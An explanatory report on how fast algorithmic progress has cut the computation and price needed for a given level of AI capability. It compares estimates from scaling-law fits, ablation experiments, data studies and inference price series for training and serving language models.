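Seppo Linnainmaa described the general method behind backpropagation in 1970, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it popular for neural networks in 1986. It works for any calculation made up of steps with known rates of change, so developers use it for text, images and Go. A general AI system can therefore benefit from an algorithmic gain of more than a millionfold. But developers can't get that gain again. Calculating an exact gradient can hardly take less computation than a forward pass, so a better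 method could reduce the computation by a factor of about three at most.

### Image recognition after 2012

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won ImageNet, a contest in sorting photographs into categories, by a wide margin. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that by 2019 a developer could match AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less training computation, a reduction of about 1.7 times per year. Over the same period, Moore's law would have made each operation about 11 times cheaper. Together, the two gains would have cut the cost of reaching AlexNet's accuracy about 484-fold.

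This is catch-up progress, because the best networks of 2019 were far more accurate than AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown also found that the transformer, introduced in 2017, matched a 2014 model on English-to-French translation with 61 times less computation.

In 2022, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated progress in image recognition by fitting a statistical model to published results. They found that the computation needed for a given accuracy halved about every nine months, a 2.5-fold reduction each year. By their estimate, better algorithms explained 25–70% of the improvement in accuracy, more computation 30–55% and more data 10–30%. The ranges are wide because developers usually adopted new methods and increased computation at the same time.

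### How a scaling law gives a compute-equivalent gain

Language models learn by predicting the next token. Their loss measures how badly they do it, so a lower loss is better. A scaling law is a formula that relates the loss to the size of the model and the amount of data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published this one in 2022:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations.

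OpenAI trained GPT-3 (2020), which has 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens. That took roughly 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, and the formula gives a loss of 2.00. A model with 15 billion parameters trained on 1.2 trillion tokens would reach the same loss with about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The compute-equivalent gain is therefore about 3, all of it from using a smaller model and more data.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, extended this type of formula to measure progress over time. They assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and data, with effective parameters and effective data each growing by a fixed percentage a year. If each doubled every 16.8 months, for example, their product, effective compute, would double every 8.4 months.

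They collected results for more than 400 language models and had enough information to use 231 of them. The models dated from 2012 to 2023, and their training computation varied by a factor of more than 100 million. The best-fitting doubling time for effective compute was 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The computation needed to reach the same loss therefore fell almost threefold each year.

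### The factor of 22,000

Ho and colleagues also applied their rate to the whole period from 2014 to 2023 and got a roughly 22,000-fold gain, which they call a naive extrapolation. No pair of models in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain.

The result is very sensitive to the doubling time. Over nine years, a doubling time of 7.5 months gives a factor of about 22,000, while the central estimate of 8.4 months gives about 7,400. The ends of the confidence interval give about 190 and 17 million.

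The method also has trouble separating better algorithms from larger budgets. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 newsletter from a research institute that tracks AI, reports that the economist Parker Whitfill found a flaw in the model, which assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. If developers with more computing power also have better methods, the estimated growth rate could be much too high or too low. Whitfill's corrections could make the estimated growth as much as nine times slower.

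Even at face value, the gain was smaller than the growth in computation, which Ho and colleagues estimated at about a millionfold over the same years. They attributed 60–95% of the improvement in performance to larger models and more data, and 5–40% to better algorithms.

The estimate also includes any gains from better training data, which the formula can't separate from gains from using the same data better. It leaves out improvements made after the main training run, such as teaching a model to reason step by step.

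### Testing the improvements one at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, used ablation experiments to look for the improvements behind developers' apparent 22,000-fold gain. They trained a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one part with an older version, and measured how much more computation the changed model needed to reach the same loss.

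| Improvement | Gain |
|---|---|
| AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each parameter, instead of ordinary gradient steps | 1.87 |
| Rescaling the numbers before each block of layers instead of after it | 1.87 |
| A newer way to mark each token's position (rotary encoding) | 1.44 |
| A newer function between layers (SwiGLU) | 1.17 |
| A simpler way to rescale the numbers | 1.09 |
| A newer schedule for reducing the step size during training | less than 1.05 |

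These gains overlap. Multiplying the separate effects of the improvements to the transformer's design and step-size schedule predicts a combined gain of a factor of 3.43, but Gundlach and colleagues measured a factor of only 1.33 when they reversed all the improvements together. An older part may perform worse in a modern design than it did in its original one, which would make its replacement look more valuable than it was.

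The researchers relied on other people's work for improvements they couldn't test well at the size of their own experiments. The largest of these was the mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of a model's parameters, for a gain of up to about twofold. Their own experiments accounted for a gain of less than tenfold, and so did the improvements taken from other research. Multiplied together, these come to less than 100-fold, which leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

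Counting operations also misses some valuable improvements. FlashAttention, for example, is an implementation of attention that saves time by moving less data to and from memory.

### When the gain grows with the training budget

Gundlach and colleagues found a possible explanation by comparing the transformer with the LSTM, the leading design for language models before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and stores information from earlier tokens in a list of numbers. The researchers trained both designs at many sizes, up to a few tens of millions of parameters.

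The LSTM needed 6.28 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 26 times as much to reach 4.4. A 2026 revision of the paper raises these figures to 7.9 and 29, and estimates a gain of about 77-fold at the amount of computation that leading developers used in 2017.

The gain grew because the two designs improve at different rates. Gundlach and colleagues took 1.9 as the part of the loss that no model could remove and fitted a curve to the rest:

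LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 ÷ C^0.067

transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 ÷ C^0.093

C is the training computation in FLOP. By these formulas, halving the removable part of the loss takes about 31,000 times more computation with an LSTM and about 1,700 times more with a transformer. The transformer's advantage grows by a factor of about 2.4 with every tenfold increase in its training computation, similar to the advantage of a classical algorithm with a better growth rate.

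Most of the newer improvements to the transformer had no such effect. An older transformer and a modern one improved at nearly the same rate, so the modern version's advantage stayed small.

The balance between parameters and data was another exception. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of the extra computation into more parameters, while Hoffmann and colleagues later recommended increasing parameters and data in equal proportion. According to the paper's formulas, switching to the newer advice saves only about 20% of the computation at 10²⁰ FLOP but cuts it nearly tenfold at 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Ho and colleagues estimated a two- to fourfold gain for the largest models.

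### How much the experiments explain

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the size of the leading models in each year. In the November 2025 version of their paper, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.2-fold a year. For 2025, they estimated a 21,400-fold gain. Switching from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 846, a better balance between parameters and data nearly 10, and everything else about 2.5.

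Ho and colleagues had found a much smaller gain from the transformer, about 7.2-fold (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 45.7). But their model allowed the gain to grow only slightly with scale, from 6.6-fold at 10²² FLOP to 7.2-fold at 10²⁵.

The larger figure depends on a very long extrapolation. According to Epoch AI, the experiments stopped at around 10¹⁸ FLOP for transformers and less than 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, while the 2025 estimate is for 2 × 10²³. An LSTM would need about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP to match a transformer trained with that much compute. Nobody has trained an LSTM on anything like that scale, and the trend seen in the experiments could change before reaching it.

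The 2026 revision lowers the total for 2023 from 6,930 to 3,360. It also varies the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction. The total then ranges from 485 to 35,860 if the curves must still match the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, and from 17 to 2.16 million if they need not. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows, but they leave its size at today's budgets very uncertain.

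The LSTM may also have been a weak baseline. Dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random during training, was standard for LSTMs because developers trained them on little data. Turning it off lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. By the LSTM formula above, matching that improvement without changing the setting would take about eight times as much computation. This one setting therefore mattered about as much as the transformer's whole measured advantage at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap further.

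### Progress without a new algorithm

A yearly rate of algorithmic progress is hard to state when the gain from an algorithm depends on scale. Suppose a developer trains the same modern transformer design every year, each time with a larger budget. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the design's compute-equivalent gain over an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year. Its gain over an ordinary transformer without a mixture of experts would stay at about 2. The measured rate therefore depends on the baseline, and it can be high even when the developer has discovered nothing new.

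Leading developers multiplied their training computation by about 4.2 each year. Some of the progress that earlier studies attributed to new ideas may therefore have come from using the transformer at larger sizes. A developer with a small budget would have seen much less of that progress. At the loss of 5.3, the first version of the paper reported a total gain of only 6.28 from all the tested improvements.

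This explanation can't account for all recent progress. The Epoch AI newsletter notes that models became more capable over the preceding year without much growth in training computation, which is easier to explain by better data. It also cautions against relying heavily on a single small experiment.

### Later estimates, from 6 to 60 times a year

Most benchmarks become too easy for new models within a few years, which makes it hard to compare models released years apart. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Different models had been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, so a statistical model could estimate each AI model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

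They then estimated how much of the improvement came from computation, using this relationship:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k measures how much extra computation helps, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, since models in the same generation share a training method. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so each year's models needed about a sixth of the computation that the previous year's models needed for the same capability.

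The estimate is fragile because k appears in an exponential. Using only the Llama 2 models gives about a 4-fold gain per year, while using only Llama 3.1 gives about 20-fold. The full range is 1-fold to 50-fold. Ho, Denain and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 gave such a different result. They also had too little data to test whether the gain depended on scale, so they assumed it didn't.

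Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studied catch-up progress directly by tracing how much training computation later models needed to reach chosen levels of capability. He estimated that the amount fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Epoch AI gives his overall guess as a factor of 20, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

Such estimates often depend on a handful of models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around five times less training computation. If that reduction were repeated every month, the computation needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. Outliers this obvious are easy to discard, but the same problem affects less extreme comparisons.

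Catch-up progress can also be faster than progress at the frontier because later developers can learn from existing models. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT while using 3% of its training computation, a saving of about 33-fold. But distillation requires the larger model to exist first, and training both models took 103% as much computation as training BERT alone.

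Like a neural emulator, distillation reduces costs for someone who already has the expensive original. It helps competitors catch up, but it doesn't directly provide a way to train a model more capable than any existing one. Ho, Denain and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate for this reason, though developers don't always disclose their use of distillation.

### How much came from better data

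In the Epoch AI newsletter, Anson Ho, the first author of the Rosetta Stone paper, gives a best guess that the computation needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. This includes training after the main run. Ho notes that such a rate would be strange if it came only from new algorithms. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year implies a difference of about a millionfold, and their designs don't differ nearly enough to make such a gain obvious.

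Better data could fill some of the gap. In 2019 GPT-2's developers trained it on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Newer collections draw on much more of the web and use programs to choose the text most likely to improve a model. Developers also generate text for the tasks they want a model to do.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on Dwarkesh Patel's website in September 2026, describes an experiment that separates the effects of newer data and newer training methods. The experiment combined a training method from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a public collection of text from each year, then scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy tests. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data gave a gain of 12.0, while newer methods gave 3.7.

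Measured together, the methods and data of 2025 were about 15 times as efficient as those of 2019, a gain of 1.57 times a year. Multiplying the separate gains from methods and data gives a much higher total of 44. Multiplying separate gains also overstated the total in the ablation experiments.

The experiment probably understates what new methods contribute to large models. Several of them prevent training from breaking down when a model is very large, which hardly matters at 10¹⁹ FLOP. Careful data selection may matter more for small models, because large ones have the capacity to learn from a wider mixture. Leading developers may train on up to 100 times as many tokens as Hoffmann's formula recommends, to make the finished model cheaper to use, so strict filtering could leave them without enough text.

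The choice of tests affects the result too. Models trained on the Pile, a collection of text that includes research papers, computer code and patents, did worse than those trained on the 2019 data. The tests mostly used ordinary English questions, so much of what the models learned from the Pile may not have helped. A programming test could have given a different ranking.

Whether better data counts as an algorithmic gain depends on how it is better. Removing duplicated or meaningless pages can help with many tasks, but adding thousands of examples that resemble a particular test, as with the ARC puzzles, is partly preparation for that test. Published estimates generally can't separate these effects. Better selection also has a limit, because most of the newer collections in the experiment came from the same archive of web pages.

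### Yearly gains compared with classical algorithms

The yearly estimates differ partly because they answer different questions. The table gives the factor by which the required training computation fell each year.

| Estimate | Basis | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Small experiments with old and new methods and data | 1.57 |
| Hernandez and Brown | Training networks to match AlexNet | 1.7 |
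| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extended to large models | 2.2 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Statistical fit for image recognition | 2.5 |
| Ho and colleagues | Statistical fit for language models | about 3 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined benchmarks, without distilled models | 6 (1–50) |
| Anson Ho, in the Epoch AI newsletter | Personal best guess for all training | 10 (2–50) |
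| Scher | Later models reaching the same capability | 16–60 |

Three sources put progress at about three or four times a year, but their similar figures don't necessarily support each other. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, argues that the sources describe different things and that two of the three are misleading. The third concerns the cost of using models, and the post attributes most of that progress to distillation.

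Even the lowest estimate in the table is high by the standards of classical algorithms. Better software made linear programming solvers about 1.66 times faster each year during their best sixteen years. The median algorithm family in Sherry and Thompson's survey improved by a factor of 1.15 a year for inputs of size one million. If AI training kept improving threefold a year, the total gain would pass a millionfold in less than 13 years. At 1.57 times a year, it would take about 31 years.

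No published comparison has shown a gain close to a millionfold in training efficiency since backpropagation. Where researchers trained both the old and new systems, the gains were 61-fold for translation, 44-fold for image recognition and up to 29-fold for the transformer over the LSTM. Estimates in the thousands come from extrapolating beyond the measurements. For full multigrid or the fast Fourier transform, by contrast, researchers can count the old method's operations without running it.

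*True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*, a forum post by a programmer, argues that deep learning's 44-fold gain was ordinary. It claims that useful improvements in how fast an algorithm's work grows with input size usually reduce the work by a factor of at least 1,000. One example is a program that counts the pairs of French and English words that appear in matching sentences. The original checked 900 million possible word pairs against each of 100,000 sentences, or 90 trillion checks. Looking only at the pairs that occur in each sentence takes about 10 million checks, a 9-million-fold reduction.

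The post also claims that deep learning had made no such breakthrough in growth rate. The later experiments with LSTMs suggest that the transformer may have been one, but its advantage over the LSTM grows only as models get larger. If training budgets stopped growing, that advantage would too, and further gains would have to come from new methods or better data.

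## Inference costs: prices, techniques and their limits

The price of inference at a given level of skill has fallen faster than most estimates of gains in training efficiency would suggest, by a factor of about 13 a year in one recent estimate. Only part of that fall comes from better algorithms.

### Where the cost of a token arises

Producing a token takes about two operations for each active parameter (one used in calculating that token). All 8 billion parameters in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B are active, so it needs about 16 billion operations per token. Nvidia's H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, enough for about 62,000 tokens. If the chip rents for $3 an hour, the arithmetic for a million tokens costs about 1.3 cents.

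A chip that serves one user comes nowhere near that. Each token depends on the one before, so the chip must read every parameter from memory again for each new token. An H100 takes about 4.8 milliseconds to read the 16 GB of parameters, but only 0.016 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. It therefore generates about 210 tokens a second, and a million tokens cost about $4.

Providers get around this by batching, or processing many users' tokens together so that the chip reads the parameters once for all of them. Each step takes hardly any longer until the batch reaches about 300 users, so batching can cut the cost per token almost 300-fold. Every token still needs as much arithmetic as before, so the algorithmic gain is a factor of 1, or no gain, and the saving comes entirely from using the chip better.

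The stored context, or key-value cache, limits batching. To write the next token, the model needs a set of numbers for every earlier token in the conversation. Llama 3.1 8B stores about 131 kilobytes per token, or 1.3 GB for a conversation of 10,000 tokens, and users with different conversations can't share it. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so only 48 such conversations fit beside the parameters, and the chip must read all 48 caches at every step. At that load, it writes about 2,000 tokens a second, at about 41 cents per million. Idle time, other memory use and profit would raise the price further.

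### Reusing earlier tokens

Storing the context takes memory, but it saves the model from processing the whole text again for each new token. Without stored context, writing 10,000 tokens would take about 50 million single-token runs of the network (1 + 2 + 3 + … + 10,000) instead of 10,000, or about 5,000 times as many. The result is the same either way, because the numbers stored for a token don't depend on the tokens that follow it.

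The gain from storing the context grows with the length of the input, as the fast Fourier transform's does, and would reach a factor of a million at 2 million tokens. But storing the context has long been standard practice and is already part of the baseline for every other technique, so it offers no further saving.

Providers can also keep the stored context between requests. This matters most for agents, which work through a task in many steps and resend the whole history to the model at each step. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the cost of coding tasks at the prices of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Tokens the provider had already processed made up 90–94% of all tokens but only 27–38% of the spending. Those shares imply that a reused token costs about a tenth as much as a new one. Without the discount, the bill would have been 3.4 to 4.4 times as high. The technique works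 only while the beginning of the text stays exactly the same.

### Using fewer parameters

A mixture of experts lowers the number of active parameters, those the model uses for each token. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, or about one in 18. A fair baseline is a dense model (one that uses every parameter) of equal quality, which could be much smaller than 671 billion. In 2025 researchers at Ant Group trained a mixture of experts with 0.85 billion active parameters that matched a dense model with 6.1 billion, about seven times as many, trained on the same amount of text.

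A mixture-of-experts model still has to hold all its experts in memory, and different tokens in a batch need different experts, so a small service gains less from the design than a large one. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compared the cost of running open models, whose parameters anyone can download. Mixture-of-experts models were usually the cheapest way to reach high scores on a science test, while dense models remained cheapest at low scores. The mixture-of-experts models were often newer, so their design may not be the only reason for their advantage at high scores.

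Distillation can also reduce the number of active parameters. In May 2025 DeepSeek trained an 8-billion-parameter model on reasoning generated by its much larger R1 model, which needs about 4.6 times as many operations per token. The small model scored 86% on a 2024 mathematics contest, level with a 235-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, it scored 61%, about the same as before the extra training and 20 points below R1, so it can replace R1 only on some tasks.

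Developers can also make a small model better by training it on far more text than usual. Like distillation, this shifts computation from inference to training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson that cutting inference computation tenfold this way takes 10 to 100 times more training computation. As with a neural emulator, this saves computation overall only if people use the model enough.

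### Storing numbers with fewer bits

Rounding each parameter from 16 bits to 4 makes a model four times smaller and four times faster to read from memory. It also introduces errors, which developers can reduce by training the model with rounded numbers. Moonshot AI did this for Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and reported that generation was roughly twice as fast. Further rounding can shrink a 4-bit model at most another fourfold, to one bit per parameter.

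Rounding numbers to fewer bits can also shrink the stored context. TurboQuant, a method from Google, first rotates each stored list of numbers at random, which spreads any unusually large value across the whole list. The numbers then fall in a predictable range, so a few fixed levels are enough to represent them. A one-bit correction keeps the rounding from biasing the model's comparisons between tokens. Google reports that the method cut the context's memory use at least sixfold with no loss of quality in its tests. It also reports that one step of the calculation ran up to eight times faster on an H100, but the baseline was 32-bit numbers, which few services use. A service that already stores its context in 8 bits per number would cut that memory only about threefold.

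The benefit of either kind of rounding depends on which numbers take up the memory. The table applies both kinds to the earlier example, with 10,000 tokens per conversation. It shows how many times more tokens per second the chip could generate, counting only the time spent reading memory.

| Change | One conversation | As many conversations as fit |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters four times smaller | 3.3 | 1.2 |
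| Stored context six times smaller | 1.1 | 6.0 |
| Both | 4.1 | 7.1 |

The fourfold and sixfold gains never combine into a 24-fold gain, because each technique shrinks only its own share of the memory traffic.

### Cheaper attention

Attention is the part of a transformer that compares each token with the earlier ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, it takes about half a million operations per earlier token. With 10,000 earlier tokens, attention accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic, so by Amdahl's law, even eliminating that arithmetic would cut the total only 1.3-fold. With 128,000 earlier tokens, attention accounts for four fifths, and the limit rises to about fivefold.

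FlashAttention gives the same result as ordinary attention with about as many operations, but it moves less data to and from memory. When a model reads a long prompt, a simple program writes a huge table of comparison scores to memory and reads it back. FlashAttention works through the table in small blocks on the chip and never stores the whole table. A 2026 version reaches up to 71% of the peak speed of Nvidia's B200 chip, so better code could make this attention calculation at most 1.4 times faster on that chip.

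Sparse attention reduces the number of operations by skipping most earlier tokens. In September 2025, DeepSeek introduced a version in which a small component that needs little compute scores every earlier token, and the main calculation uses only the 2,048 with the highest scores. With 128,000 earlier tokens, the main calculation handles about 62 times fewer. DeepSeek cut its prices by more than half at the same time. However, the small component must still score every earlier token, and it can miss one that matters. The method skips nothing in texts shorter than 2,048 tokens.

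### Guessing ahead

Speculative decoding uses otherwise idle arithmetic capacity. A small model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the predictions in one pass, keeping those before the first one it rejects. With a suitable rule for accepting predictions, each possible output has exactly the same probability as if the large model had generated it alone.

If the small model guesses four tokens, and each has an 80% chance of being right when the ones before it are, the large model produces an average of 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41, or about 3.4, tokens per pass. But it does the arithmetic for five, so operations per token rise by about half. Speculative decoding therefore saves time only when the chip would otherwise be waiting for memory. The 2025 paper on EAGLE-3, a version of the method, reports speed-ups of up to 6.5 times, but only 1.38 times the output when the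 chip was serving a batch of 64.

### What the techniques save together

Hernandez and Brown observed that gains from hardware and from algorithms multiply. Gains from inference techniques often don't, because several of the techniques relieve the same bottleneck. Multiplying the best figures above for experts, distillation, 4-bit parameters, compressed context and guessing ahead gives a factor of about 5,000, which no service should expect. Experts and distillation both reduce the active parameters, so using one leaves less to gain from the other. Guessing ahead needs idle arithmetic capacity, which batching is meant to use up.

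A more realistic estimate for a busy service is a 10-fold gain, which is the 7.1-fold gain from the table multiplied by about 1.4 for guessing ahead. If the developer can also find a model that does the job equally well with a seventh of the active parameters, the total might reach 70-fold. These figures are rough, and a service that already uses some of these techniques would gain less.

OpenAI's recent gains are much smaller. Its *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that rewriting kernels, the programs that carry out a model's arithmetic, helped cut the cost of serving GPT-5.6 Sol by 20%. Other experiments made token generation over 15% more efficient. If these gains don't overlap, together they amount to a factor of about 1.4. An engineering post quoted by Willison (2026) describes the work as finding calculations that the system could do in advance, skip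 or run in parallel.

On the same day, OpenAI cut the price of the smaller Luna model fivefold and left Sol's price unchanged. The reported savings are too small to explain Luna's price cut. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) points to pressure from cheaper Chinese models, and Willison notes that the cut made Luna cheaper than a rival Google model. Prices can therefore fall much more than computing costs, and most of the long-run evidence on inference consists of prices.

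### The price of a fixed level of skill

A model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024, according to Stanford's AI Index, as cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. The price fell 286-fold in under two years. In Epoch AI's price table, the first tenfold drop came within about three months, when OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo at $2.

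The price fell further for GPT-3, and the causes are easier to separate. The venture capital firm a16z compared GPT-3's 2021 price of $60 with the 2024 price of $0.06 for Llama 3.2 3B, which has about the same score on a test of general knowledge. That is a 1,000-fold drop. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and the Llama model about 3.2 billion, so the smaller size accounts for a factor of about 55. The remaining factor of about 18 came from cheaper chips, better serving and lower margins. It includes a factor of three from 2022, when OpenAI cut the price of GPT-3 itself from $60 to $20.

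Epoch AI repeated this kind of comparison for many tests and levels of performance. Prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of about 50. The top of that range rests on little data. The series for models that matched GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond has only four models over seven months. Their prices fell about 60-fold, from $7.50 to $0.12, and a trend line through them gives a decline of about 870-fold a year. The cheapest, Microsoft's Phi 4, was trained largely on text generated by other models. Epoch AI cautions that the fastest declines were recent and may not last.

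These figures also leave out how many tokens a model uses. A model that reasons at length can have a low price per token and still be expensive to use. In *The Plunging Price of Thought*, a report of September 2026, Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI counted all the tokens used and tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and game skills. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, they found that this cost had fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year.

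Their most striking example is the cost of scoring about 81% on GPQA Diamond, which fell 725-fold in less than 18 months, from $0.30 a question with OpenAI's o3 in early 2025 to $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna. Since Luna's price cut in July, $0.0004 buys about 330 tokens of output. Before the cut it would have bought 67, hardly enough to read the question and work out an answer, so the figure probably uses the new price. If so, a factor of five in the 725-fold drop came from the price cut, with no change to the model.

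The decline also slows with time. Costs fell by an average of 66% a quarter (75-fold a year) when a model had just reached a new level, but by 32% a quarter (less than fivefold a year) two years later. Emberson and Roodman suggest that a company with a new capability can charge a premium until competitors catch up, though they did not test this. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* adds that production costs need not fall at the same rate as prices.

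### Separating algorithms from hardware and competition

*The Price of Progress* tries to isolate the algorithmic part. Gundlach and colleagues calculated what it cost to run each model on a test between April 2024 and November 2025, multiplying the number of tokens it used by the lowest price on offer. They then estimated how fast the cost of a given score fell among the models that offered the best value. It fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold a year on a mathematics test. The estimate for a programming test was 4.7-fold a year, but it rests on so few models that the true figure could be anything from a slight rise to a 32-fold fall.

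To remove the effect of competition, they looked only at open models. Any company can run these, so the price should stay close to the cost of the computation. The price of these models fell about 4.6- or 4.7-fold a year on both the science and mathematics tests. They then divided by the yearly improvement in hardware, which left a fall of about 3.2-fold a year. This figure includes gains from distillation and from better data, designs and code.

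The hardware step is slightly uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the same computation gets 30% cheaper each year, but the title of the source they cite refers to 30% more performance per dollar, which means computation gets only 23% cheaper. Using 23% would raise the result to about 3.5.

Which models are included matters much more. Among all open models, including those that were poor value at release, the hardware-adjusted cost of a given science score did not clearly fall. The estimated yearly reduction factor is 0.85, meaning a slight rise, with a 90% range from 0.43 to 1.70. A threefold gain therefore describes the best-value models and would overstate progress for a typical model. Buyers looking for the best deal do care most about these models, though, and developers of the others may have been aiming at speed or different skills.

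*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* takes the agreement between this figure and the yearly gain in training as a sign that both measure the same underlying progress. Some agreement is expected, since a method that achieves the same skill with a smaller model lowers both training and inference costs.

### Price per token and price per task

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measures prices as a statistical agency would, covering the whole market instead of the cheapest model at each capability level. It uses 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers and a capability scale built from test scores. Following each model's own price from month to month gives a fall of only 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, because providers rarely reprice old models. Adjusting for capability gives a fall of about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. All of that decline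 came from new models that were more capable at similar prices.

Half of the decline came in two months of 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. From January to July 2026 the index did not fall. The index also depends on which tests are used to build the capability scale. Zhu found signs that six of the ten most important tests had leaked into training data. Leaving out those six barely changed the ranking of the models, but it lowered the estimated decline to about 30% a year, and under two of the three statistical treatments the data could no longer rule out a decline of zero.

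Price per task can move differently from price per token, in either direction. According to Epoch AI, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million, so the total cost fell roughly threefold even though each token cost about three times as much. The total cost rises when a buyer switches to a model that reasons at length. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that reasoning models cost on average 31.5 times as much per token as others. They usually write more tokens too.

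Zhu could not establish whether the price per task fell once capability was taken into account. An early version reported a result, but the November revision withdraws it. The token counts come from a single measurement in mid-2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month, so they can't show whether models became more concise. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models behind Emberson and Roodman's 13-fold estimate, too few to confirm or contradict it.

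| Estimate | What it follows | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, price table | Cheapest token at a fixed score | 9–900 (median about 50) |
| Emberson and Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a fixed score, all tokens counted | 13 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a fixed score, best-value models | 5–10 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, open models, adjusted for hardware | The algorithmic part of that fall | about 3 |
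| Du | Price per token of budget models | 1.9 |
| Zhu | Price per token across the market, adjusted for capability | 1.7 |

### Why spending rises while prices fall

Total spending is the price per token times the tokens per task times the number of tasks. If the same work becomes 13 times cheaper and people ask for 20 times as much of it, they spend about 50% more.

Users also move on to better models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as each level of performance became cheaper. In their example, the price per unit of inference falls tenfold, but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, so the best result costs ten times more. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved only about half as fast when they held cost constant.

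Agents raise inference costs because they call the model many times for one task. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tested agents that answer questions using company data. At October 2026 prices, the average task cost $0.055 with the Chinese model GLM and $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra. Splitting the work among several cooperating agents multiplied the cost by 1.7 to 4, depending on the group of models. The research firm Gartner, cited in Clubic's *L'IA coûte 725 fois moins cher*, forecasts that the inference cost of an agent-based process could rise more than fivefold by 2028 despite more efficient models.

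Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that inference costs have risen because models now complete longer tasks. It estimates that leading models still cost only about 3% of what a person would charge for the longest tasks they can finish half the time, and that this share has not risen as the models have improved.

### Has any price fallen a millionfold?

No published price series shows a millionfold fall for a fixed capability. The largest measured declines are about 1,000-fold over three years for GPT-3-level performance, 725-fold in under 18 months for o3's science score, and 8,800-fold for the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The starting cost for ARC-AGI-1 was an estimate, and it came from an unusually wasteful setting. These declines can't be multiplied together because each is for a different capability.

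Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports a fall of "hundreds of thousands of times within just five years", based on Emberson and Roodman's work. A 13-fold fall each year compounds to about 371,000-fold over five years and would reach a millionfold in 5.4 years. But their data begin in 2023, and the earlier part of the curve is an extrapolation. No model available in 2021 could have scored 81% on GPQA Diamond at any price, so the starting price is hypothetical.

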